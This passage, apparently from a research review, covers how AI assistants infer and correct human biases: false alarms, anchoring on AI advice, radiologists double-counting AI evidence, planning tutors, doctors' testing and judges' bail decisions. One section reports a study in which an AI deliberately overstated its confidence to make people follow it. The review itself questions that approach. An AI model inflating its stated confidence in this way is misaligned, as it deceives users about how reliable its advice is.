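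Other errors cancelled out on average. If the person would have chosen the same thing from either list, and the observer is equally likely to mistake either list for the other, the average loss is provably zero. In that case, the observer is overconfident when they assume too short a list and underconfident when they assume too long a list.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options and checking it with the person. Checking seems to matter more, because in the lunch example even the longest list leaves the assistant 95% sure of the wrong answer. The simulations mostly used random lists, so they don't show how often real people's oversights cause reversals.

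### When half the alarms are false

An assistant can use the right kind of model and still misjudge many individuals. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 users have a bias, and a detector is right 80% of the time for people with and without it:

| Users | Flagged as biased | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with the bias | 160 | 40 |
| 800 without it | 160 | 640 |

Half of the 320 people the detector flags are unbiased. If only 5% of users had the bias, rather than 20%, the unbiased share of those flagged would be 83%. If 20% had the bias and the detector were right 95% of the time, the share would still be 17%.

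Whether to act on a flag depends on how much a correction helps biased people and harms unbiased people. If it helps a biased person by 5 and harms an unbiased person by 2, correcting everyone flagged produces a net gain of 480. If the harm to an unbiased person is 6, there is a net loss of 160.

Requiring two flags would reduce the unbiased share of flagged people to 20%, but only if the two tests make independent mistakes. The assistant would also miss 72 biased people instead of 40. If the same unusual habit triggers both tests, the second one adds little.

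Testing people more thoroughly can burden them. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations of staged failures, an unbiased person experienced an average of 16.1 failures when the observer forced their choices, and 9.6 when it waited for them to choose the option themselves. Even at the lower rate, testing 800 unbiased users would cause about 7,700 failures. Biechy and colleagues think that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users, and that detecting a bias doesn't mean an assistant can correct it.

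### People unlike the average

A designer with little data on a new user may apply the average for a group, which is most misleading for unusual people. Suppose an assistant assumes everyone has a γ of 1 per day and sees someone take 10 today instead of 15 tomorrow. It attributes the choice to impatience, but this person doesn't discount at all and needs the money today to pay rent. Advice to wait would be wrong for them, although it might suit most of the group.

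A better approach starts from the group average and gives more weight to the person's own choices as they accumulate. For example, suppose the group gives in to a temptation 60% of the time, this person gives in 10% of the time, and the assistant gives the group average as much weight as ten observed choices. Its estimate of how often this person gives in would typically fall to 35% after ten choices and 15% after 90. An unusual person therefore gets unsuitable help for longer than a typical one.

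Fitting one model to many people can also hide differences in what they want. Kim and colleagues fitted a single reward function to all their pedestrians, so if one pedestrian cared unusually little about finishing early, this might appear in the model as a difference in how far ahead that pedestrian planned.

### Keeping several models in play

An assistant can consider several models of a person's biases at once and use the person's choices to infer which fits best. This helps if one of the models is roughly right. For example, Kim and colleagues predicted people's actions better by mixing several planning depths than by assuming that people look all the way ahead. The assistant should also consider models in which the person's way of choosing changes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that most earlier work on reward inference assumes it is fixed.

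Bayes' rule only compares the models of the person that the assistant is considering. The assistant can become almost certain of a model that gives each of the person's choices a probability of 0.3, just because the other models give each one 0.2. A model it isn't considering might have given each choice 0.7.

### Noticing when none fits

The assistant therefore also needs to check how well its best model fits. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) does this by treating β as a measure of confidence in the model instead of a measure of the person's rationality. If someone moves in ways the model can't explain, the estimate of β falls and the robot becomes more cautious. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), the robot gradually shifts towards preparing for the worst case as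 the fit gets worse.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to learning what people want. When β is low, the model predicts nearly the same behaviour whatever the person wants, so the robot learns little from what they do. Learning little is sensible when the model doesn't fit, given how badly the Boltzmann rule did in the simulations by Chan and colleagues.

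Twelve people tested this by pushing a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. In half of the tasks, they were correcting something missing from the robot's model, such as the angle of the cup. In those tasks, estimating β led to significantly better behaviour than keeping it fixed, and participants reported less unwanted learning. When the model did include what they were correcting, the two methods performed about equally well. The experimenters had told the participants what the robot should do, which made it possible to check the result.

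The method can miss a flaw in its model if a wrong explanation happens to fit the person's behavior. In another test, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot's model didn't include. Some of their movements also avoided a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they were protecting it. A check on β could also miss a consistent bias, such as that of the daily smoker who wants to quit.

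More recent software includes similar checks. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes a package that trains neural networks on simulated data to quickly estimate a model's parameters from real data. The package can detect when the real data look unlike the simulations, which may make the estimates meaningless. Researchers are still working on how to get good estimates from such data.

### Asking, and advice that people can refuse

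The assistant can ask the person for information its model is missing. In the lunch example, the assistant is 99% sure that the person likes spending money. Asking which dishes they noticed would reduce that to 27%. People can also answer that question more easily than one about their own biases. But the assistant has to suspect that its list is wrong before it asks, and frequent questions would become a nuisance.

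Limiting help to advice that people can refuse reduces the harm from unnoticed errors in the model, though it doesn't correct them. If 90% of the 160 unbiased people in the false-alarm example reject the unnecessary advice, it misleads 16 of them instead of all 160. In De Peuter and Kaski's simulations, the manager still got most of the benefit from advice when the assistant assumed the wrong bias. A refusal also gives the assistant new evidence, although in Zhu and colleagues' model of proposals, a person may refuse a suggestion either because it is bad or because it is too hard to check.

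For these reasons, when a user model hasn't been tested on real people, the best default seems to be to give advice the person can refuse, and to ask questions when a wrong guess would do serious harm. Being able to refuse offers the least protection to people whose own bias makes the bad advice look good, because an assistant with the wrong model of that bias can't identify when to withhold the advice.

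## Can an AI correct the way people use its own advice?

Being able to refuse an AI's advice protects people only if they refuse it when they should. They may follow the AI when their own judgement is better (*over-reliance*) or dismiss it when it is right (*under-reliance*). They may stay too close to its answer (*anchoring*, in the usual psychological sense). They may also count the same evidence twice, once when they notice it themselves and again when the AI reports it.

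These biases concern the assistant's own output, so it has an unusually direct way to correct them. It can change when it gives advice, what the advice contains, or how confident it sounds. Researchers have tested versions of all three on people.

### How much weight the AI's answer gets

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model a person who chooses between two answers using what they believed beforehand, the evidence they can see, and the AI's prediction. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from these three sources. A biased person raises each one to a power first:

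final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

All three powers are 1 for someone who reasons correctly. A β above 1 represents anchoring on the AI, and a γ above 1 represents confirmation bias.

Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will fail a class. The prior odds are even, and the student's record favours failure by 3 to 1. The AI, which is right 70% of the time, predicts a pass. With β = 1, the person gives failure a 56% chance and overrules the AI. With β = 2, the person gives failure a 36% chance and accepts the AI's prediction.

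The same answer could come from a false belief. If the person weighs everything correctly but thinks the AI is right 85% of the time, they give failure a 35% chance, almost the same as the anchored person. This ambiguity affects Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, because they told participants the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of its predictions were right in the test phase of the first experiment. Some of what looks like anchoring may therefore have been a sensible response to a false claim.

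### More time to disagree

Anchoring may happen because moving away from an answer takes effort, so people stop too early. If so, more time should reduce anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues tested this on 47 people recruited online, who practised on 15 students and then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction in view. Each person had 10 seconds per student in one block, and 15, 20 and 25 seconds in the others. They couldn't move on until the time ran out.

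For eight of the students, the researchers replaced a correct AI prediction with the wrong one. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the fitted trend, disagreement rose by about 1 percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Participants disagreed with the AI about the other students roughly 10% of the time, however long they had.

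This is reasonable evidence that extra time helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but it doesn't show that extra time works by weakening anchoring. The participants had ten facts to read about each student, so some of the improvement could come from having time to finish reading. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that worked without the AI under the same time limits.

### Spending the time where the AI is unsure

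People have limited time for each decision, and anchoring on the AI's answer does no harm when that answer is right. Rastogi and colleagues therefore propose giving the minimum time to cases where the AI is confident and the remaining time to the others. They prove that this is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time if extra time never lowers average accuracy when the AI is unsure and never raises it when the AI is confident. The second condition would fail if the AI often made confident mistakes that a person could spot with more time.

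They tested the rule on 479 people, who judged 40 students each. The participants could see three facts about each student that the AI could not, so they had something to add. Half of the cases were ones where the AI's confidence was below 75%. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. The groups did as follows:

| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
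| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if it was unsure and 10 if not | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and told whether the AI was unsure | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The time rule made almost no difference by itself. Rastogi and colleagues suspect it made people distrust the AI, because they had a long time to examine its weakest predictions and little time for its best ones. People under this rule agreed with 84% of the AI's confident predictions, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random times.

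Telling people when the AI was unsure helped them resist its mistakes. But everyone who got this information was also subject to the time rule, so the information alone may explain the improvement. This group was still 18 percentage points less accurate on these cases than people who never saw the AI's answer. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups that had the AI.

### Estimating reliance that nobody can see

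An assistant that wants to correct over-reliance first has to measure it, and counting how often someone agrees with the AI isn't enough. They might have given the same answer without it. If p is the chance that they would have chosen the AI's answer anyway, and r is the chance that they switch to it when they would have chosen something else, then

chance of agreeing = p + (1 − p) × r

Suppose two doctors each agree with an AI 80% of the time. Without help, the first would have chosen the AI's answer 60% of the time, so r = (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.5. The second would have chosen it 75% of the time, so r = (0.8 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.2.

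The simplest way to observe r is to have people answer first, then show them the advice and see whether they switch. Most software shows the advice immediately, which leaves p hidden. A program can still estimate p if the person answers some other questions without help. It infers their ability from those answers, and the difficulty of each question from how other people did on it unaided. Together these give the chance that this person would have got this question right:

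log-odds of a correct answer = s × ability − difficulty

where s measures how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. The program then finds the values of r that best explain the answers people gave with the advice in view. It can let r depend on how confident the AI was and how confident the person would probably have been.

Researchers have checked such estimates on online volunteers who named the objects in distorted photographs. The hidden reliance estimated for one group resembled the switching researchers observed directly in another. Both groups followed the AI most when they were probably unsure and the AI was confident. But these volunteers saw the correct answer after every picture, so they had a much better chance than most people to learn when to trust an AI.

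The method also assumes that people think as hard with the AI's answer on the screen as they do without it. If the first doctor now thinks less hard and would reach the AI's answer alone only 50% of the time, their true r is 0.6 and the program underestimates their reliance.

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) also models a person's unaided judgement first, and then the AI's influence on it. For a new person, it starts from the population average, as the earlier approach does, and adjusts to their initial decisions if these become available.

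A high r can be appropriate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's performance to that of the best possible combination of their own predictions and the AI's. By that standard, the second doctor's r of 0.2 could be too low if the AI is excellent, or too high if the AI's predictions add no information to the doctor's own.

### Radiologists who neither ignore the AI nor use it well

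Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read old chest X-rays and estimated the probability that each patient had various abnormalities. With each patient's X-ray, they saw an AI's predictions, the clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers scored the estimates against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

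Comparing different radiologists would have required a very large number of them, since their skill varies so much. So each one worked under all four conditions, in one of three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 under each condition.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one.
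- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to those predictions but didn't improve their average accuracy. Having the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they did have useful information to add to the AI's predictions.

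The average combines gains and losses in accuracy that cancel out. AI predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out an abnormality less accurate. More information should never make someone who reasons correctly less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been making a systematic mistake.

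### Counting the same shadow twice

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used the second and third designs, in which the same radiologist read the same X-ray with and without the AI. They fitted the formula

log-odds with the AI = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log-odds without the AI

The AI's evidence is measured as how likely its prediction would be if the patient had the abnormality, divided by how likely it would be if they didn't. A correct reasoner has b = d = 1 and allows for the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's, which come from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how much the AI's prediction added to what each radiologist had already reported, then tested whether radiologists behaved as if they allowed for this overlap.

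In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (b = 0.26, d = 0.88). They also misjudged that evidence by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

Underweighting the AI can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who only underweights it still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Double counting can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain abnormality and the AI gives this patient a 40% chance. For patients in general, that is evidence in favour, with a ratio of 2.7. But the radiologist has noticed a shadow and already thinks 60%. When a patient with such a shadow really has the abnormality, the AI usually gives a higher figure, so 40% is actually evidence against. These are the results if it is half as likely in patients who have the abnormality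 as in those who don't (all the figures are invented except b and d):

| How the radiologist uses the AI's 40% | Their new probability |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 43% |
| Ignores overlap, with the estimated weights (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) | 65% |
| Ignores overlap, but gives the AI full weight (b = 1, d = 0.88) | 79% |

In cases like this one, the radiologists' distrust of the AI partly offsets their other mistake. Persuading them to trust it more without teaching them about the overlap would make their decisions worse.

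The accuracy data fit this explanation. In 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap would push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the AI's predictions increased the average error in those readings by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, it would push the radiologist in the right direction without going too far, and the predictions reduced the average error by 0.095. In the rest, where the radiologist could overshoot, the predictions increased it by 0.032.

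The formula describes what the radiologists did but doesn't explain why. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI works. The weights also varied between individuals, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, so a correction based on the averages would suit some of them badly.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which patients should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Their rule assigns each patient based only on the AI's prediction, and weighs the cost of mistakes against $10 for each patient a radiologist assesses.

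For airspace opacity, an unusually white area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if missing an opacity costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that there is no opacity, its prediction helps radiologists, but the AI alone does better. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better without its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should be shown the AI's prediction in far more cases.

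Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, has since argued in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," he said, according to the radiologists' society RSNA (2025).

Dividing the cases avoids the bias instead of correcting it, and the right division will change as the AI does. The AI in this experiment dates from 2019 and uses only the X-ray. It might be better to give more of the cases to a newer AI that also used the patient's history. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. If they knew they received only the cases that were difficult for an AI, they might start to see abnormalities where there are none. Agarwal and colleagues say that training might improve how radiologists use AI, but they didn't test it.

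### Overstating the AI's confidence

If people give advice too little weight, an AI could compensate by exaggerating its confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and could then move the marker. The advice was the average of earlier volunteers' answers, used in place of an AI's.

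People changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore built a user model with two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will respond to the advice at all, and another predicts how far they will move if they do. They trained the networks on about 7,900 responses from 246 people, then used them to find the version of the AI's confidence that should lead to the most accurate final answers:

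log-odds shown = u × real log-odds + w

With u = 1 and w = 0, the AI shows its real confidence. Raising w to 1 would make it show 80% when it is 60% sure, and never less than 73%. The optimised version also had a large w, because the user model predicted that people would get little from advice unless the AI showed fairly high confidence.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then gave new participants either the real or the altered confidence. The altered version improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a British sample of 50 people per task, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The gain was statistically significant when the researchers combined the British and American data.

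The obvious objection is that the AI misstates its confidence. If it shows 80% when its confidence is 60%, four out of ten such predictions will be wrong, but someone who takes the figure at face value will expect two. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead people, but say they wanted to show why designers should model the user and aren't recommending the method for practical use. They also suggest that the altered figure is a nudge that helps people absorb what the real one means, and that the method could be deployed if the model of the user were accurate enough.

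That reply is weaker than it may seem, because the experiment hardly tested whether the user model was accurate. For paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time and people alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more often would have improved their answers. The adjustment was also the same for everyone, so it would mislead people who already gave the advice enough weight. It might also stop working once people noticed that the AI was wrong more often than it claimed. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people adapt over time.

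Exaggerating would be especially bad with the radiologists. To make up for a b of 0.26, an AI whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% would have to report 96%. This would also magnify the effect of counting the same shadow twice.

### Choosing the kind of help

An AI can vary how much it reveals instead of misstating its confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the right support depends on the task and on what evidence people have for checking the AI's output. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues at Harvard trained a program to choose the support for each question.

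Their participants read about a fictional person and chose which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. For each question, the program could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The choice depended on the question's topic, how well the participant had done so far, whether the AI was right, and the participant's *need for cognition*, which is how inclined someone is to think hard when they don't have to.

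The program learned from 142 people who had received these kinds of help more or less at random. It used *reinforcement learning*, which finds the actions that lead to the most reward, with

reward = (1 − λ) × (correct answer now) + λ × (correct answer later, without help)

One version was trained for accuracy (λ = 0) and another for learning (λ = 1). The first experiment, with 316 participants, compared both versions with an AI that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. The second, with 964 participants, added a version trained for both aims, an AI that gave only explanations, and one that chose the kind of help at random.

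| Comparison | 316 people | 964 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: trained for accuracy, against always recommending | Better | Better |
| Accuracy: trained for accuracy, against trained for learning | Better only for people with a high need for cognition | Better |
| Learning: trained for learning, against always recommending | No significant difference | At least as good |
| Learning: trained for learning, against trained for accuracy | Better only for people with a low need for cognition | No significant difference |

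In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the version trained for accuracy, compared with 59% on their own and 71% for the AI alone. Harvard's engineering school presented the results in 2026 as a possible answer to over-reliance.

The accuracy result has a serious weakness. The program was supposed to use the AI's uncertainty as an input, but Buçinca and colleagues simplified this by giving it whether the AI's answer was correct. It learned to show recommendations that were right and to offer no help when they were wrong. A real assistant doesn't have that information. If it did, it could recommend the other set of exercises whenever its first choice was wrong, and be right every time.

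The experiments also give little evidence that adapting to the person improved accuracy. The help that the program chose for accuracy didn't differ significantly between people with a high and a low need for cognition. When the aim was learning, people with a low need for cognition more often got an explanation without a recommendation, or the button, but their learning benefited only in the smaller experiment. Buçinca and colleagues think learning was harder to improve partly because none of the four kinds of help reliably teaches people much.

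They also found that explanations without a recommendation led to more over-reliance than the other kinds of help, even though people with a low need for cognition had learned more from the version that used these explanations most. People can apparently think about an AI's explanation, learn from it, and still follow it to the wrong answer. An assistant that treated every such mistake as laziness might therefore withdraw the help that was teaching them.

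## Has correcting inferred biases improved real decisions?

People also make mistakes unrelated to an AI's advice, such as overlooking distant consequences, letting one case influence the next, or selling the wrong shares. Researchers have looked for such mistakes in real people and real records, and some have tried to correct them. The clearest improvements so far have come from teaching people to plan.

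### Teaching people to look ahead

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a tutor that comments on how people think through a decision rather than on what they choose. In their game, a player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps and collects a reward at each stop. The rewards start out hidden, and the player can click to reveal one for $1 of game money. These clicks show which consequences the player considers, and in what order.

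Rewards at the first stop are between −4 and 4, while those at the last stop are −48, −24, 24 or 48. Suppose a player can click only once. If they click on a last stop, half the time they find a positive reward, worth 36 on average, and go there. Otherwise they take another route, worth 0 on average. The click is therefore worth 18, or 17 after the fee. The same calculation for a first stop gives 1.5, or 0.5 after the fee.

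The tutor does a fuller version of this calculation that allows for later clicks. It then compares each click with the best one available:

loss = value of the best click − value of the player's click

After a poor click, the tutor highlights the clicks that would have been better and makes the player wait, with longer waits for larger losses. A player who moves the spider without looking at anything waits 42 seconds.

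It teaches the strategy that is best after subtracting the cost of looking, in keeping with computational rationality. The player checks the last stops first and, as soon as they find a 48, goes straight to it without checking the stops on the way.

In each experiment, some people practised with this feedback, some with feedback on their moves ("You should have moved left"), and some with none. Everyone then took a test without feedback. A score of 0 matches choosing routes at random, and 100 matches the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

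| Test | People recruited | Feedback on clicks | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight-planning game | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight-planning game, a day after practice | 297 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Game with equally variable rewards at every step, after practice on it | 179 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 1,380 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

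In the first experiment, people who had received feedback on their clicks started with a last stop in 98% of test rounds, compared with 66% for people who had received no feedback. This difference accounted for the whole improvement in scores. The benefit lasted at least a day. About a sixth of participants didn't return for the delayed test, but the share was similar in all three groups.

The road trip is the most demanding test of transfer. Players had to reach any city with an airport and could look up hotel prices along the way for about $1 per search. The cheapest airport hotel cost $100 and the other airport hotels at least $320, while hotels elsewhere cost between $130 and $145. It was therefore worth checking the airport cities first, just as it had been worth checking the last stops first in the web.

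People who had practised with feedback on their clicks checked an airport hotel first on 46% of trips, compared with 39% for the other two groups that played the web game. Their lead was statistically significant over the group without feedback, but not over the group with feedback on moves. They had just answered questions about how the game's lesson could help someone plan a road trip. Callaway and colleagues accept that the training would probably transfer less well outside an experiment.

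In another experiment, with 417 people, pointing out the better click wasn't enough by itself. People who received both the waits and this information scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for those who received neither. Those who received only the waits scored 77.7 and those who received only the information scored 71.8, and neither score differed significantly from the score with no feedback. An assistant that only explains a better way to plan may therefore achieve less than this tutor did.

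People can also overuse the strategy that the tutor teaches. In a follow-up experiment, participants kept using it in a setting where it had no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues think researchers should solve this problem before anyone deploys such tutors.

The tutor detects each player's errors individually but doesn't estimate a lasting bias for each person. The game defines what players want, and the clicks they have to make reveal much of their planning. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* goes further by inferring a person's strategy from their clicks. In data from a tutoring experiment, six types of strategy covered 96.5% of what people did. A future tutor could use this method to give different lessons to people who never look ahead and people who look at too much.

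### Changing the order of cases

Someone who reviews many applications in a row may let their recent decisions affect the next one. A simple model of this is

log-odds of accepting = quality of the application + a × recent decisions

where "recent decisions" is 1 after a run of acceptances and −1 after a run of rejections. In this invented example, take an application that the reviewer would accept half the time on its own merits. With a = 0.8, the reviewer accepts it 69% of the time after a run of acceptances and 31% of the time after a run of rejections.

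A program can use an estimate of this effect to adjust old decisions that probably depended on neighbouring decisions, or to arrange new cases in an order that weakens the effect. *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhof, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022) tested both approaches.

Adjusting records of past decisions can bring them closer to an independent standard, but it can't show that anyone would decide better, because the reviewers have already made those decisions. The evidence about live decisions comes from an experiment with people recruited online, in which reordering the cases reduced the bias and increased agreement with the correct answers by 7%.

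This is a fairly direct test of using an inferred bias to improve a decision. The program bases its estimate on the reviewer's recent decisions, so the estimate describes their current state more than a permanent trait. But the test used online participants, and admissions officers have more experience and more at stake. Reordering the cases also teaches the reviewer nothing, so there is little reason to expect the benefit to continue when cases arrive in their usual order.

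### Doctors who test the wrong patients

Reviewing records is harder when the decision being studied determines which outcomes are observed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, faced this problem in studying how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. Their data covered 246,265 emergency visits to one large hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on two thirds of the data to predict whether a test would be positive, using only information available when the doctor decided. They compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions in the remaining third.

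When doctors test a patient whom the model rates as low-risk, the result helps show whether the doctors or the model was right. There is no such result if they decide not to test a patient rated as high-risk. They may have overlooked the danger or seen something reassuring that isn't in the records.

The second possibility is serious. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had recordings of the heart's electrical activity for some patients, and adding these to the model lowered the predicted risk for all the highest-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested. A program that used only its first predictions would have overstated the doctors' mistakes.

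They therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Those at high predicted risk had heart attacks and other serious cardiac events at rates well above the clinical guidelines' threshold for testing. A third of these events were fatal. Many of these patients hadn't received the cheap, harmless tests that doctors order when they slightly suspect heart trouble, which suggests that the doctors had overlooked the risk.

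Further evidence came from differences between shifts. Some groups of staff test more often than others, and a patient's arrival time largely determines which group they see. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts when staff tested most had a death rate 2.5 percentage points lower over the following year, a reduction of 32%. For patients as a whole, arriving during such a shift made no significant difference. This is good evidence that testing more high-risk patients would save lives, provided the staff on these shifts didn't also give better care in other ways.

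The same doctors also tested many patients who were unlikely to benefit. The tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which hospitals would usually consider acceptable, but 62% of them cost more than $150,000 per year saved.

Finding that doctors test low-risk patients but skip high-risk ones helps to distinguish a mistake from a preference. Suppose testing is worthwhile when the risk is above 2%, but a doctor earns money from each test and so tests anyone above 1%. If the doctor judges risk correctly, they will test some people unnecessarily but still test everyone above 2%. Money can't easily explain why a doctor would skip people at high risk while testing people at low risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that the doctors misjudge the risk.

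The model that best predicts whom doctors test for a heart attack is simpler than the one that best predicts the test results, which is consistent with doctors having limited attention or memory. Doctors also give too much weight to symptoms that stand out or seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

These estimates describe the hospital's doctors as a group, and the study didn't try to correct anyone. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) proposes cutting tests for patients at predictably low risk and giving some of them to untested patients at high risk. It is unclear whether doctors would go along with this, and there is reason for caution because the radiologists described earlier became no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's predictions. Simply paying doctors to test less could make things worse, because the staff who test the fewest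 patients also miss more of those at high risk.

### Judges who never see what would have happened

Bail decisions raise the same problem. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the defendant is released. In the records that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) analysed, judges set bail for 31% of defendants, and 45% of those were eventually released. The rest, about 17% of all defendants, have no outcome to check.

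Suppose that 100 defendants look identical in the records. A judge releases 60 of them, and six miss their court date. If the other 40 would have missed court at the same rate, the judge jailed 36 people who would have appeared. But the judge may have jailed those 40 because of something said at the hearing, and half of them might have missed court if released.

Judges may consider facts that are missing from the court data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes one who took into account that a defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction. Filling in the missing outcomes by assumption is also risky. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) found that different ways of doing so could lead to substantially different predictions.

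One partial solution is to compare strict judges with lenient ones. *Man and machine* (2026) describes how researchers did this in a court that assigned cases to judges at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and six of them miss court. A lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 of them miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the extra 20 people account for eight missed dates, a rate of 40%. This method provides no information about the 20 people whom even the lenient judge would jail.

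Ashesh Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses such differences to set limits on what the missing outcomes could be. He then tests whether accurate predictions, combined with any stable view of how bad each kind of error is, could explain a judge's decisions. If no such view fits, the judge must be misjudging risk. By this test, at least 20% of the judges he studied in New York City made systematic mistakes.

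Unlike the heart-attack study, this one tests individual judges. But it has to assume that some facts about a defendant affect only the judge's prediction, and not how much the judge minds jailing that person. This assumption can't be inferred from the decisions alone, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. For example, if a judge is lenient towards young defendants because jail would harm them more, a test that treated age as relevant only to risk could mistake this for an error. Rambachan also estimates what would happen if an algorithm replaced judges where they make mistakes, but the estimate is calculated from past cases, and no judge received any help.

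### Advice where people are likely to be wrong

A hiring experiment tested whether knowing where people make mistakes can improve their decisions. According to Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind*, Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin asked people to make 25 simulated hiring decisions. One algorithm gave recommendations only when a person was likely to be unsure or wrong. People who used it made more accurate decisions than people who worked alone or used an algorithm designed purely to predict well.

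The study used real participants but not real jobs. Its result supports targeting advice at likely errors, but the algorithm doesn't need to identify why someone would make them. It could target a case that everyone finds difficult without attributing a bias to any particular person.

### Investors and robo-advice

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, used investment records to study how people invested their own money when they started using a *robo-adviser*, software that recommends a portfolio. The software based its recommendations on each investor's holdings and preferences and didn't estimate their biases.

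The effects depended on how many different shares people owned beforehand:

| Shares owned before | Spread of investments | Ups and downs in value | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five | Wider | Smaller | Better |
| More than ten | Barely changed | Somewhat smaller | No change on average |

The second group also traded more after adopting the tool. Their average performance didn't fall, but the extra trades could easily leave them worse off if each one has a fee.

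D'Acunto and colleagues report that three biases weakened in both groups but didn't disappear. The *disposition effect* is a tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. *Trend chasing* means buying shares because they have recently risen. The *rank effect* is a tendency to trade a portfolio's best and worst performers more than those in the middle. In a presentation of the study, the researchers list the change in biases as unexpected.

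The change has at least two possible explanations. The investors may have become better at choosing shares, or the software may have chosen more of their trades for them. If the second is right, the biases would probably return when people stopped using the software.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change the software caused. *Discussion on "The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising"* (An, 2018) raises the study's comparison of adopters before and after adoption as one of the issues to examine. People choose when to adopt the tool, and someone who has just decided to take investing more seriously might have improved without it. Adopters also had more money invested and traded more than other customers, so the results may not apply to people who avoid these tools.

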